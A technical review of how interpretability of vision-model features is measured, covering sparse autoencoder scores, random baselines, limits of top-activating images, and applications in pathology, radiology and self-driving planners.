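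A feature can match an attribute for the wrong reason. In one of the SAEs, a feature matched "sports ball", and its four top-activating images all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature may be responding to the tennis setting. Removing the ball from a picture would test this.

Klotz and colleagues made such pairs of pictures with Flux2, an image-editing model. In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In synCOCO, the second picture lacks one kind of object. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. They checked every scene pair by hand, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs, so about one in ten unflagged pairs is probably faulty.

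Their TAPAScore measures whether the matched group responds in the right direction. For each pair, a group scores 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where Δ_add is the average for the attribute that was added and Δ_rem the average for the one that was removed. Suppose that in 100 pairs where a plain breast becomes spotted, the "spotted" group switches on 45 times and off 5 times, so Δ_add is 0.40. If the "plain" group switches off 30 times and on 10 times, Δ_rem is −0.20 and the score is 0.60. The maximum is 2 for birds but 1 for scenes, where nothing is added, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

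Klotz and colleagues also looked at groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone. These groups switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds, which the researchers consider low. Switches in opposite directions largely cancel out in the TAPAScore, so they probably don't inflate the results, but the 21% rate suggests that the bird groups aren't very selective. Some of the unwanted switching may come from imperfect edits or from features that several attributes share, such as one for yellow.

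### Trained and untrained SAEs

A score for SAEs should at least be higher for a trained one than for one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations:

| Score | What it measures | Does it separate trained from untrained? |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity Score | Whether the images that activate a feature look alike | Hardly, on either dataset |
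| FMS | How well a predictor can link features to attributes | Hardly on birds, but yes on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | The untrained SAE scores higher |
| Matching score | Fit between groups and annotations | Yes, on both |
| TAPAScore | Response to a changed attribute | Yes, with untrained SAEs near zero |

A plausible explanation for CKNNA's result is that an untrained SAE computes random mixtures of the original numbers, which tend to keep similar images close together. The score may therefore correctly measure whether similar images stay close, but this has little to do with concepts.

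This comparison puts the Monosemanticity Score at a disadvantage. Matching uses at most the three best features for each attribute, while the researchers averaged the Monosemanticity Score over all features, a use they acknowledge it was not designed for. A trained SAE could have many clear features and still have an unremarkable average. Comparing only the matched features would be fairer. But studies do report such averages as evidence that one SAE is more interpretable than another, and this result is a good reason to distrust those averages when they are reported without an untrained baseline.

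### How dictionary size changes the result

For SAEs trained on CLIP, the best dictionary size depended on the type of SAE, the dataset and the score. The matching scores here have the untrained baseline subtracted.

| SAE type | Matching score, birds | TAPAScore, birds | TAPAScore, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 features | Follows the matching score | Falls after 512 to 1,024 |
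| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Rises until 2,048, but lower overall |
| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls after 512 to 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

(The four types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Matryoshka also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one.)

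On birds, larger TopK dictionaries fitted the annotations better, but their matched features responded less reliably when the attribute was changed in the edited pictures. The edited pictures are useful because they reveal this weakness, which the annotation score alone would not. Across all the SAEs, however, the two scores rose together on birds. On scenes, the scores were almost unrelated for groups of features and negatively related for single features.

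Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are best and that very large dictionaries can make SAEs less interpretable, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. Interpretability declined much less with DINOv2, and on bird images the Matryoshka SAE had its best TAPAScores at the largest sizes. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed new bird images worse as they grew, which the researchers attribute to overfitting a small dataset. An SAE trained on millions of image patches might not have that problem.

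The limit of three features per group could also lower the TAPAScore of large SAEs. If a large SAE has a separate feature for each kind of spotted breast, three features will miss some kinds, and the score will fall even if each feature is perfectly clear. The researchers chose three because matching scores levelled off there, but matching scores don't always move with the TAPAScore.

### Harder baselines from language models

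An SAE with entirely random weights is an easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze part of the SAE at random values, or kept its directions near their random starting points, and trained the rest. On a language model, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE found the model's own features. The score may still be informative, because the trained parts may have learned something real. Klotz and colleagues didn't test their scores against partly trained SAEs.

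Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the directions, at least on data like this.

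Another test is to randomise the network and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with language models and often got interpretability scores close to those for trained networks, especially with larger models. The features from random networks tended to respond to single words, so they were easy to explain but showed nothing the network had learned. Features from a random vision model could similarly respond to colour, as they did in the untrained ResNet-50 that scored above chance on the Machine Interpretability Score. Many bird attributes are colours, so an SAE for an untrained vision model might match a fair number of them. Klotz and colleagues randomised the SAE but kept the trained CLIP, so their check can't rule this out.

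Training provides another known answer, since a score that keeps falling while an SAE trains is probably measuring the wrong thing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found this decline in two widely used scores for language-model SAEs. One is computed by removing the features that matter most to a classifier for one class and checking whether performance on that class drops more than on others. Filus and Pokuciński used a related procedure to support their score for vision SAEs, but they removed only four features, while Chanin saw the decline when removing 500. When Chanin removed few features, the score was noisy and could change considerably if the test was repeated on the same SAE with a different random seed.

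### A good fit and a clear feature

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their two tests as necessary conditions. A metric that fails shouldn't be used alone, but one that passes can still be poor, as the flaw in cosine similarity shows. The checks on SAEs have the same limit.

All the tests that use labels also share Network Dissection's weakness of treating a good fit to a label as interpretability. In their bird images, Klotz and colleagues matched a group of features to the label "orange upperparts". All four of the group's top-activating images showed birds with orange plumage, but in three the orange was on the underparts. Those three counted as errors under the annotations, though the pattern is clear enough that most people would describe the group correctly at a glance.

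## What a unit's strongest images can and cannot tell

Most of the scores described so far rely on images from the ends of a unit's activation range. The forced-choice task and the Machine Interpretability Score use the photographs that activate a unit most and least, and MILAN bases its labels on the top 15. Inferring a unit's general behavior from these images requires a guess about the rest of its range, and that guess is wrong in some simple cases.

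### Two units with the same extremes

Suppose that the yellowness *x* of a picture runs from 0 (no yellow) to 1 (entirely yellow), and that two units depend on nothing else:

$$A(x) = x^{10}, \qquad B(x) = 1 - (1 - x)^{10}$$

Both units have their lowest value, 0, on a picture with no yellow and their highest value, 1, on an entirely yellow one, so feature visualization would produce the same yellow image for both. Ordinary photographs lie in between, where A is almost inactive and B is almost fully active. At *x* = 0.3, A is about 0.000006 and B is 0.97. At *x* = 0.5, they are 0.001 and 0.999.

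Someone who knows only the extremes must make the same prediction for both units. At *x* = 0.5, any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them, so always guessing 0.5 would do about as well.

### What the theorems rule out

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this argument in *Don't trust your eyes*. They suppose that someone knows which images give a unit its maximum and minimum values, knows those values, and can use any rule to predict the unit's value on other images. Guessing the midpoint of the two values keeps the error to at most half the unit's range. The theorems establish what else the person would need to know about the unit to guarantee a smaller error.

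| What the person knows about the unit | Can they predict its value? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as pixel values increase | No | No |
| It is convex (its graph never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
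| It is a weighted sum of several pixels, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of a single pixel, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that predictions aren't guaranteed to be right, even if they often would be. For a weighted sum, the images with the highest and lowest responses sometimes determine the response to every other image, but not always. Suppose each image has two pixels, *x₁* and *x₂*, with values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The units 0.9*x₁* + 0.1(1 − *x₂*) and 0.1*x₁* + 0.9(1 − *x₂*) both reach their maximum of 1 when only the first pixel is bright and their minimum of 0 when only the second is. But when both pixels are bright, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

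A known limit on how fast a unit's response can change doesn't help if it allows twice the rate of a straight path from minimum to maximum. Tiny changes to an image can greatly alter the output of ordinary networks, so any valid limit for them is probably too loose. Networks trained to resist such changes should be more predictable. This fits the nine-model study, in which visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained this way helped people more than those of the ordinary one.

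### Do trained networks contain such units?

The theorems concern the worst case, meaning the largest error on any possible image, including random noise that no camera would produce. They show that a misleading unit with the same extremes exists, but not that training on photographs would ever produce it. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they do not establish how often this happens.

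People predict better than chance in the forced-choice task, both with photographs and with feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since a way of reading the images that works for one unit must fail for some other unit with the same extremes. But that failure matters only if the other unit exists in real networks. People did well on average across hundreds of randomly drawn units, which suggests that seriously misleading units are uncommon, at least when the test images are also extreme. This evidence is of little help in the middle of the range, where A and B differ, and accuracy fell sharply even on slightly less extreme images.

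Using photographs instead of synthetic images doesn't avoid the theoretical problem, because two units can share their top nine photographs and respond quite differently to the tenth.

The theory also suggests that units closer to a simple weighted sum should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet by starting the optimization from a strongly activating photograph and measuring how sharply its path turned. Units whose paths were straighter at the start were easier for people to understand (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and human score). The path's overall distance from a straight line had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

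### Synthetic images inside an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They also looked for misleading visualizations in an unaltered network. If a synthetic image of corn shows how a network recognizes corn, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as a photograph of corn does.

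They tested this on the last layer of GoogLeNet, which has one unit per class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. They compared the activations for each visualization with those for photographs of the same class at every layer. They rescaled the similarity so that 1 is the typical value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

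The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The researchers tested whether any unusual picture would give this result. They measured how similarly the network processes photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, it processed two photographs of the same class from either dataset much more similarly than a visualization and a photograph. Unfamiliar photographs therefore don't give this result, though visualizations may simply be far more unusual than any photograph.

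Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That is a reasonable conclusion for the last-layer units they tested, but they used only one visualization method and one network. Their result also has more to do with how a unit is activated than with what it detects. A visualization can correctly show that a unit detects cats but activate it through different earlier units than photographs of cats do. It would then be a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats in photographs.

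Top-activating images pass this check automatically because they are photographs, but they can still mislead. If every training picture of a cow shows grass, a unit that detects grass may have top images full of cows. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check too. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them.

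### Most of a neuron's effect lies elsewhere

Even if we read a unit's top images correctly, they may cover little of what the unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then calculated how much of the total change came from the photographs that activate the neuron most.

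| Photographs with the highest activation | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, first layer | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

CLIP-Dissect names a neuron using only the 100 photographs that activate it most strongly. These photographs account for just 1.5% of the effect, although that is more than seven times what their number would suggest.

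The method probably exaggerates the importance of ordinary photographs. A neuron with the same positive value on every image would carry no information about the images, yet setting it to zero could change the output on all of them. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average instead of zero would remove the effect of this constant part. That would probably raise the top images' share above 1.5%, but it seems unlikely to make it a majority.

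Images that activate a unit less strongly can also show a different subject. One neuron responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Another responds to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level. The top images alone would miss the first neuron's response to animals and the second's response to other kinds of birds.

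#### Explaining the whole range

Linear Explanations, the method that came first in the crowdsourced test of labels, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights to activations from the whole range:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here *P(cᵢ | x)* is the probability that image *x* contains concept *cᵢ*, taken from either labels or SigLIP. If the explanation is "3 × corn + 1 × bus", a photograph with a 90% chance of containing corn and a 10% chance of containing a bus gets 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.8.

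For neurons near the end of the ResNet-50, predictions from Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new photographs, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.09 for MILAN's. Much of the gain comes from allowing several concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues limited Linear Explanations to one concept per neuron, the correlation was 0.24. Covering the whole range of activations isn't enough by itself. Clustered Compositional Explanations, which divides the range into five parts, reached only 0.15 with fifteen concepts.

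A harder test is to replace the neuron's activations with those predicted from the explanation and measure how much the network's output changes. An explanation scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than using the neuron's average activation for every image. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and the older methods at most 0.02, so even the better explanations leave out most of what these neurons contribute.

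These results are all for neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that top images may describe the features of a sparse autoencoder better than they describe neurons, because each feature is more likely to respond to one thing. A feature inactive on most photographs also has less behaviour to explain. But a feature active on 1% of 50,000 photographs is active on 500, and a display of nine shows less than 2% of those.

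### A meaning that depends on the dataset

A unit's top images also depend on which dataset researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an older language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

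Each dataset on its own suggested a clear meaning for a neuron, but a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top-activating or random, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons. Patterns appeared about as often for random directions (82%), but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

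Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two causes. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. The datasets also occupy separate regions, so each has a different group of sentences at its edge. The pattern in such a group is real, but it may not hold beyond that edge of that dataset.

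Comparing the raw activations would sometimes have given a warning. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so every top sentence in one dataset activated the neuron more than any of the top sentences in the other.

Image models may be less prone to this, since random directions matched labels much less often than neurons did in Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem in image models, where neurons got different names depending on which of two sets of photographs was used. The risk seems greatest for foundation models, because researchers often study them with ImageNet, a small and particular sample of what the models were trained on. For example, a DINOv3 feature for computer screenshots would still have nine top images in a set of animal photographs, and if these all showed zebras,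 a researcher might mistake it for a zebra feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### Sampling from the whole range

Newer visualization methods try to show what a feature responds to without going straight to the maximum. Zhou and colleagues, whose EnergyDPS images did best in the study with human and AI raters, start from the distribution of natural images *p(x)* and give more weight to images with a higher activation *s(x)*:

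$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

This distribution is the closest to natural images of all those with the same average activation, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The parameter β controls how strongly the activation counts. Suppose 1% of pictures show corn and have an activation of 3, 4% show buses and have an activation of 1, and the rest have an activation of 0. With β = 1, corn makes up 16% of the sample and buses 9%, so both are much more common than in natural images. With β = 3, corn makes up 98% and buses 1%, and the sample is hardly better than a list of top images. In practice, a diffusion model (an image generator that gradually removes noise) is used in place of *p(x)*, and the feature's activation steers it.

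An example from Zhou and colleagues shows why it is worth looking at images from the middle of the activation range. At lower activations, the images for one DINOv3 feature show green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, often with no ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appears and the surroundings vary more. From the strongest images alone, the feature would seem to be only about the ball.

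The rater study didn't test this advantage. To compare the methods fairly, Zhou and colleagues matched the activation of the generated images to that of the top four ImageNet photographs, so the raters saw only the upper end of the range. The raters also never rated the photographs, which had beaten synthetic images in the forced-choice experiments. EnergyDPS's lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.13 to 1.33 points across the four human raters.

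The images also depend on what the diffusion model was trained to generate. If its training data included no tennis courts, its images can't show that a feature responds to them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet generator with one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

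## What studies in medical imaging and driving show

Most of the evidence so far comes from everyday photographs and lay raters. Radiologists and safety engineers work with different images and have to act on what a feature shows, perhaps by questioning a diagnosis or rejecting a planned manoeuvre. Researchers have recently started training SAEs on medical imaging and driving models, but few have tested the resulting features with the people who would use them.

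### CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv3 with BiomedParse, a model built for medical images. They used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights as a baseline. For each of the three networks, they trained SAEs with 32 settings, using 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans.

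They call their score monosemanticity, but it isn't the Monosemanticity Score of Pach and colleagues. It uses organ labels for a feature's ten top-activating images:

$$M = C \times \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 121}\right)$$

Here *C* is the average overlap between the organ lists of two images (the number of organs they share divided by the number that appear in either). *H* is the entropy of the organ counts, which is 0 if only one organ appears and log 121 if all 121 labelled organs appear equally often.

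Ten slices score 1 if they show only the brain. If all ten show the same four abdominal organs, *C* is still 1, but *H* is log 4 and the score drops to 0.71. With ten organs it would be 0.52. The score therefore favours features for parts of the body with few labelled organs, even if a feature for the abdomen is just as consistent.

An SAE's score is the average over its ten best features. These are the ranges over the 32 settings:

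| Network | Monosemanticity | R² (share of variation reproduced) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.649–0.841 |
| BiomedParse | 0.036–0.394 | 0.890–0.941 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.038–0.202 | 0.587–0.915 |

Wesp and colleagues write that the random baseline falls well below both trained models, but this is clearly true only for DINOv3, whose worst SAE scores higher than the best random one. The ranges for BiomedParse and the random network overlap, and the lowest score of all comes from an SAE for the trained BiomedParse. With unfavourable settings, an SAE for a trained medical model can therefore score no higher than one for a random network.

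DINOv3's lead is in an average over the ten best features, which doesn't show how the thousands of others compare. In the SAEs that the researchers selected for closer study, each with 8,192 features, the two models had similar numbers of features whose top images shared more organs than random sets of images do (3,577 for DINOv3 and 3,682 for BiomedParse).

#### How much ten features can do

The researchers also measured how well ten SAE features predict an image's anatomy, compared with the model's full output of 1,024 or 1,536 numbers. They report that ten features recover 87.8% of the full output's performance for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3.

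Performance is measured in AUC, and guessing scores 0.5. The full outputs reach 0.907 and 0.912, so guessing alone would count as recovering 55% of full performance. If the published percentages are plain ratios, ten features give AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. Even with so few features, that is still a large share of the distance from guessing to full performance (73% and 61%).

The tasks were anatomical and the dataset leaves out pathological cases, so none of this concerns diagnosis yet. A feature that identifies a liver perfectly could still be useless for finding a tumour in it.

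Wesp and colleagues tested the features with a vision-language model, MedGemma, rather than with radiologists. MedGemma described 100 of the highest-scoring features from each of DINOv3 and BiomedParse, and a separate run then had to pick the right description out of five for the same images. It succeeded for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features. Guessing would succeed for about 20. The four wrong descriptions belonged to other features chosen at random, so telling a head scan from an abdominal one would often be enough to find the right description. The paper calls expert evaluation "a key next step".

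In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) applied an SAE to Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their radiology reports, and studied images that do contain disease. The features most active for a finding such as a mass or a suspicious calcification often matched the regions marked in the data, but Nakka also found confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions. Network Dissection provides the same kind of evidence, which doesn't show whether the features would help a radiologist read the mammogram better.

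### Auditing a skin-cancer model

A study of a melanoma classifier shows more fully how feature names can be useful, because researchers used them to try to repair the model. The classifier, an older convolutional network called VGG-16, sorts close-up photographs of skin into melanoma and non-melanoma.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* converted each unit's top-activating images into vectors with a CLIP model trained on skin lesions, then compared these with short text descriptions. Some descriptions, such as "ragged border", came from the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving). Others named things that shouldn't affect a diagnosis, such as hairs, rulers and plasters.

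In the network, unit 403 responded to measurement scales, unit 508 to blue plasters and unit 272 to reddened skin. The researchers then traced predictions back to the units and found that the network relied strongly on plasters and red skin when it predicted "not melanoma". A plaster beside a melanoma could therefore make the network more likely to miss the cancer.

They tried two repairs. The first removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. The second discarded training images with artefacts and retrained the network on images with artificial artefacts pasted in at random, so that artefacts no longer predicted anything. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

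When the researchers added artefacts to the test images, removing the 40 units made the network only slightly less sensitive to them, and a red tint still cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining made it much less sensitive. The researchers could tell from the units' names what to fix, but removing those units didn't fix it, presumably because other units also carried information about redness. Testing the pruned network only on clean images would have suggested that the problem was solved.

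The human evidence in this study comes from more than 218 crowd workers who judged sets of ImageNet pictures. Their judgments correlated at above 0.74 with the SemanticLens measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity. This supports the measures for everyday objects and lay people, but it isn't evidence that a dermatologist would find the melanoma units clear.

### Showing features to doctors

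*Histoscope* comes closest to the usual rating study with experts as the raters. It is an open-source tool for inspecting SAE features of models that process microscope images of tissue. The researchers trained an SAE on the outputs of one such model, UNI, for colorectal tissue. Two pathologists then judged panels of images in a blinded study. They confirmed all 50 features that the tool had labelled monosemantic, and judged 82% of all panels to be monosemantic.

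The 50 out of 50 is a good result for the tool's label. The 82% is harder to interpret without the same figure for random directions, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators judged random directions to be as meaningful as neurons.

In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts can interpret synthetic images. They put a simple classifier on top of UNI, with nine types of colorectal tissue as its classes in one version and eleven cancers in another, and generated images that strongly activate each class. Four pathologists labelled these images and real ones. Their accuracy and agreement were higher for the real images in all 42 comparisons, much as lay raters had done better with photographs than with feature visualizations. Colour may partly explain the gap, since the synthetic images don't reproduce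 the stains that pathologists are used to. The pathologists found cancers that look alike under the microscope harder to tell apart, and disagreed more about them.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists marked images of a muscle disease, and the researchers compared these markings with reference outlines and the model's heatmaps. The radiologists also commented on the heatmaps and rated their trust on a five-point scale. The study tested explanations with suitable users, but the heatmaps explain whole predictions rather than features, and trust ratings don't measure whether diagnoses improved.

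These studies didn't test doctors and lay people on the same features, so they can't show how much the two groups differ. In the first forced-choice experiments, lay participants did about as well as people who knew neural networks, but both groups could recognise everything in the photographs. A lay rater might match two tissue images by texture and pass such a test without knowing which differences matter medically. A good score from crowd workers is therefore weak evidence that doctors would find a tool's features interpretable.

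### Features with pathologists' names

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, involved experts earlier, using their annotations to train the features. Gleason grading describes prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged, in patterns numbered 3 to 5, with 5 the most serious. The researchers first trained an SAE with 2,048 features on biopsies, then trained it further on 812 tissue samples. In each sample, three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. At the end, 69 features had names.

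The training was partly meant to make these features match the pathologists' vocabulary, so the results on new images matter more. In biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform features identified image patches containing cribriform glands with an AUC of 0.849. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.723 to 0.984, because the test covered only 21 patients. Some features also fit their names better than others. Of the 24 cribriform features, 20 were more strongly associated with cribriform glands than with any other structure, but only 1 of the 5 features for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands) was most strongly associated with comedonecrosis.

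#### Removing the named features

A separate network reads all 2,048 features and assigns the patterns. To see whether it depends on the named ones, the researchers set them to zero and counted how many regions it still assigned to each pattern. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, equal in number and active equally often. On 100 test slides the assignments changed as follows:

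| Pattern | Named features removed | Change with named features removed | Change with random sets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

Most interpretability scores lack this kind of intervention, and its effects are far larger than those of the controls. However, the random sets match the named features only in how often they are active, not in where. The named features supply about 42% of the total activation in tumours, compared with 12% in other tissue, so a stricter control would use unnamed features that are also active mainly in tumours.

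Removing the features for well-formed glands, which belong to pattern 3, also led the network to assign pattern 4 to 52% more regions. A pathologist who switched off a feature to see what it contributes would get a more serious reading in many places rather than an uncertain one.

A map made from the pattern 5 features can show signs of pattern 5 that the grading network doesn't use. On 101 tissue samples kept out of training, the map agreed with six pathologists' outlines at AUCs of 0.846 to 0.919. The grading network takes the same features as input but reached only 0.670 to 0.896, possibly because it was trained on biopsies rather than samples of this type. The map could help a pathologist catch a wrong grade, but treating it as the reason for the grade would be misleading.

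We don't know whether pathologists would catch more wrong grades with the maps and the removal tool. Zafeiriou and colleagues propose a study in which pathologists grade with both, but they haven't run it.

#### Useful without a name

The system's agreement with one pathologist also varied with the scanner. It was 0.804 on images from a Leica scanner and 0.660 on images from a Hamamatsu, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

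Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, used SAE features to reduce this kind of problem. Using images of the same prostate tissue from two acquisition set-ups, they trained a simple classifier to identify the set-up from an image's features. They then set the features most useful to that classifier to zero and trained a second classifier on the rest to predict relapse within five years. This improved predictions on images acquired in other ways, although the best number of features to remove depended on the images.

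The procedure does not require anyone to understand the features. The team used the first classifier's weights to choose which features to remove, then looked at example images to see what they had removed. A performance gain from editing features therefore does not prove that the features are interpretable, which also matters for the driving studies.

### Driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path, without separate modules that engineers could test one by one. Two teams published SAE studies of such models in 2026, and each wrote that it knew of no earlier study of this kind.

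*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight). Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, and the most active group identified the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes.

That is less remarkable than it sounds, because the planner receives the instruction as an input and most scenes have the same answer. The accuracies for the three instructions (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) imply that 78% to 89% of scenes are straight, so always answering "straight" would be right that often.

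The team recombined pictures, instructions and motion histories to measure how much the features depend on the picture. The picture alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and the car's motion.

The researchers also edited pictures while keeping the other inputs fixed. In one scene, turning a green light red strongly changed a handful of features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. To test whether features that respond to such edits also cause braking, they increased features by hand. Across three kinds of edit (red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians), the effect on braking had the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. A feature's response to the edit only weakly predicted its effect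 on braking. The correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

The features helped a small add-on choose better paths, reducing error by 3.44%. The same add-on achieved 80% of that gain with the planner's raw activations, and a version with a randomly initialised encoder, trained for the task, reduced error by 2.86%. The SAE itself therefore accounts for only about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of the reduction. All the tests compared planned paths with recorded drives, so the planned paths never affected what happened next.

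#### Removing three features from a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined planners that score many possible paths and choose the best. They inferred what each feature represents from the scenes that activated it most, using heatmaps as further evidence. Several features that responded to a car ahead also influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. Their explanation is that cars often queue at lights, so the planner learned to associate the two. This matters to engineers because cars can also queue where there is no light.

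They then removed three features and measured the effect with an overall driving score that rewards safe and lawful progress:

| Measure | With the SAE | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on drivable ground | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

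Inserting the SAE had already made the planner worse, so the fairer comparison is with the original planner's 0.524. The gain is then 0.069 rather than 0.096. The planner also makes slower progress, which may or may not be worth the gain.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing these three features in particular. One of the other SAEs that Motzkus and Bernhard tried, with 1,024 features, raised the overall score to 0.552 with nothing removed, so changing this planner's internal numbers can evidently improve it by luck. Removing random sets of three features, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did with larger sets, would show how often such lucky improvements happen. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence on the planner's scores rather than for a meaning that anyone had checked, so the result has the same limitation as the scanner experiment.

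In both driving studies, the researchers interpreted the features themselves. Neither study reports a test in which human raters had to predict where a feature would be active, name it, or use it to spot a bad plan. The studies therefore offer some evidence that features affect behaviour, but almost none that people understand them.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

None of the results above shows a doctor catching a mistake, or a driver rejecting a dangerous plan, because of a feature. The closest they come is researchers finding faults in their own models, as in the skin-cancer audit. Finding such faults is useful to developers, but it is a different task from deciding whether to believe a particular prediction.

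Experiments on other kinds of explanation for that second purpose have had discouraging results. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including heatmaps and comparisons with example images, on nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when these were wrong, and didn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. The lists of concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested were also of little help.

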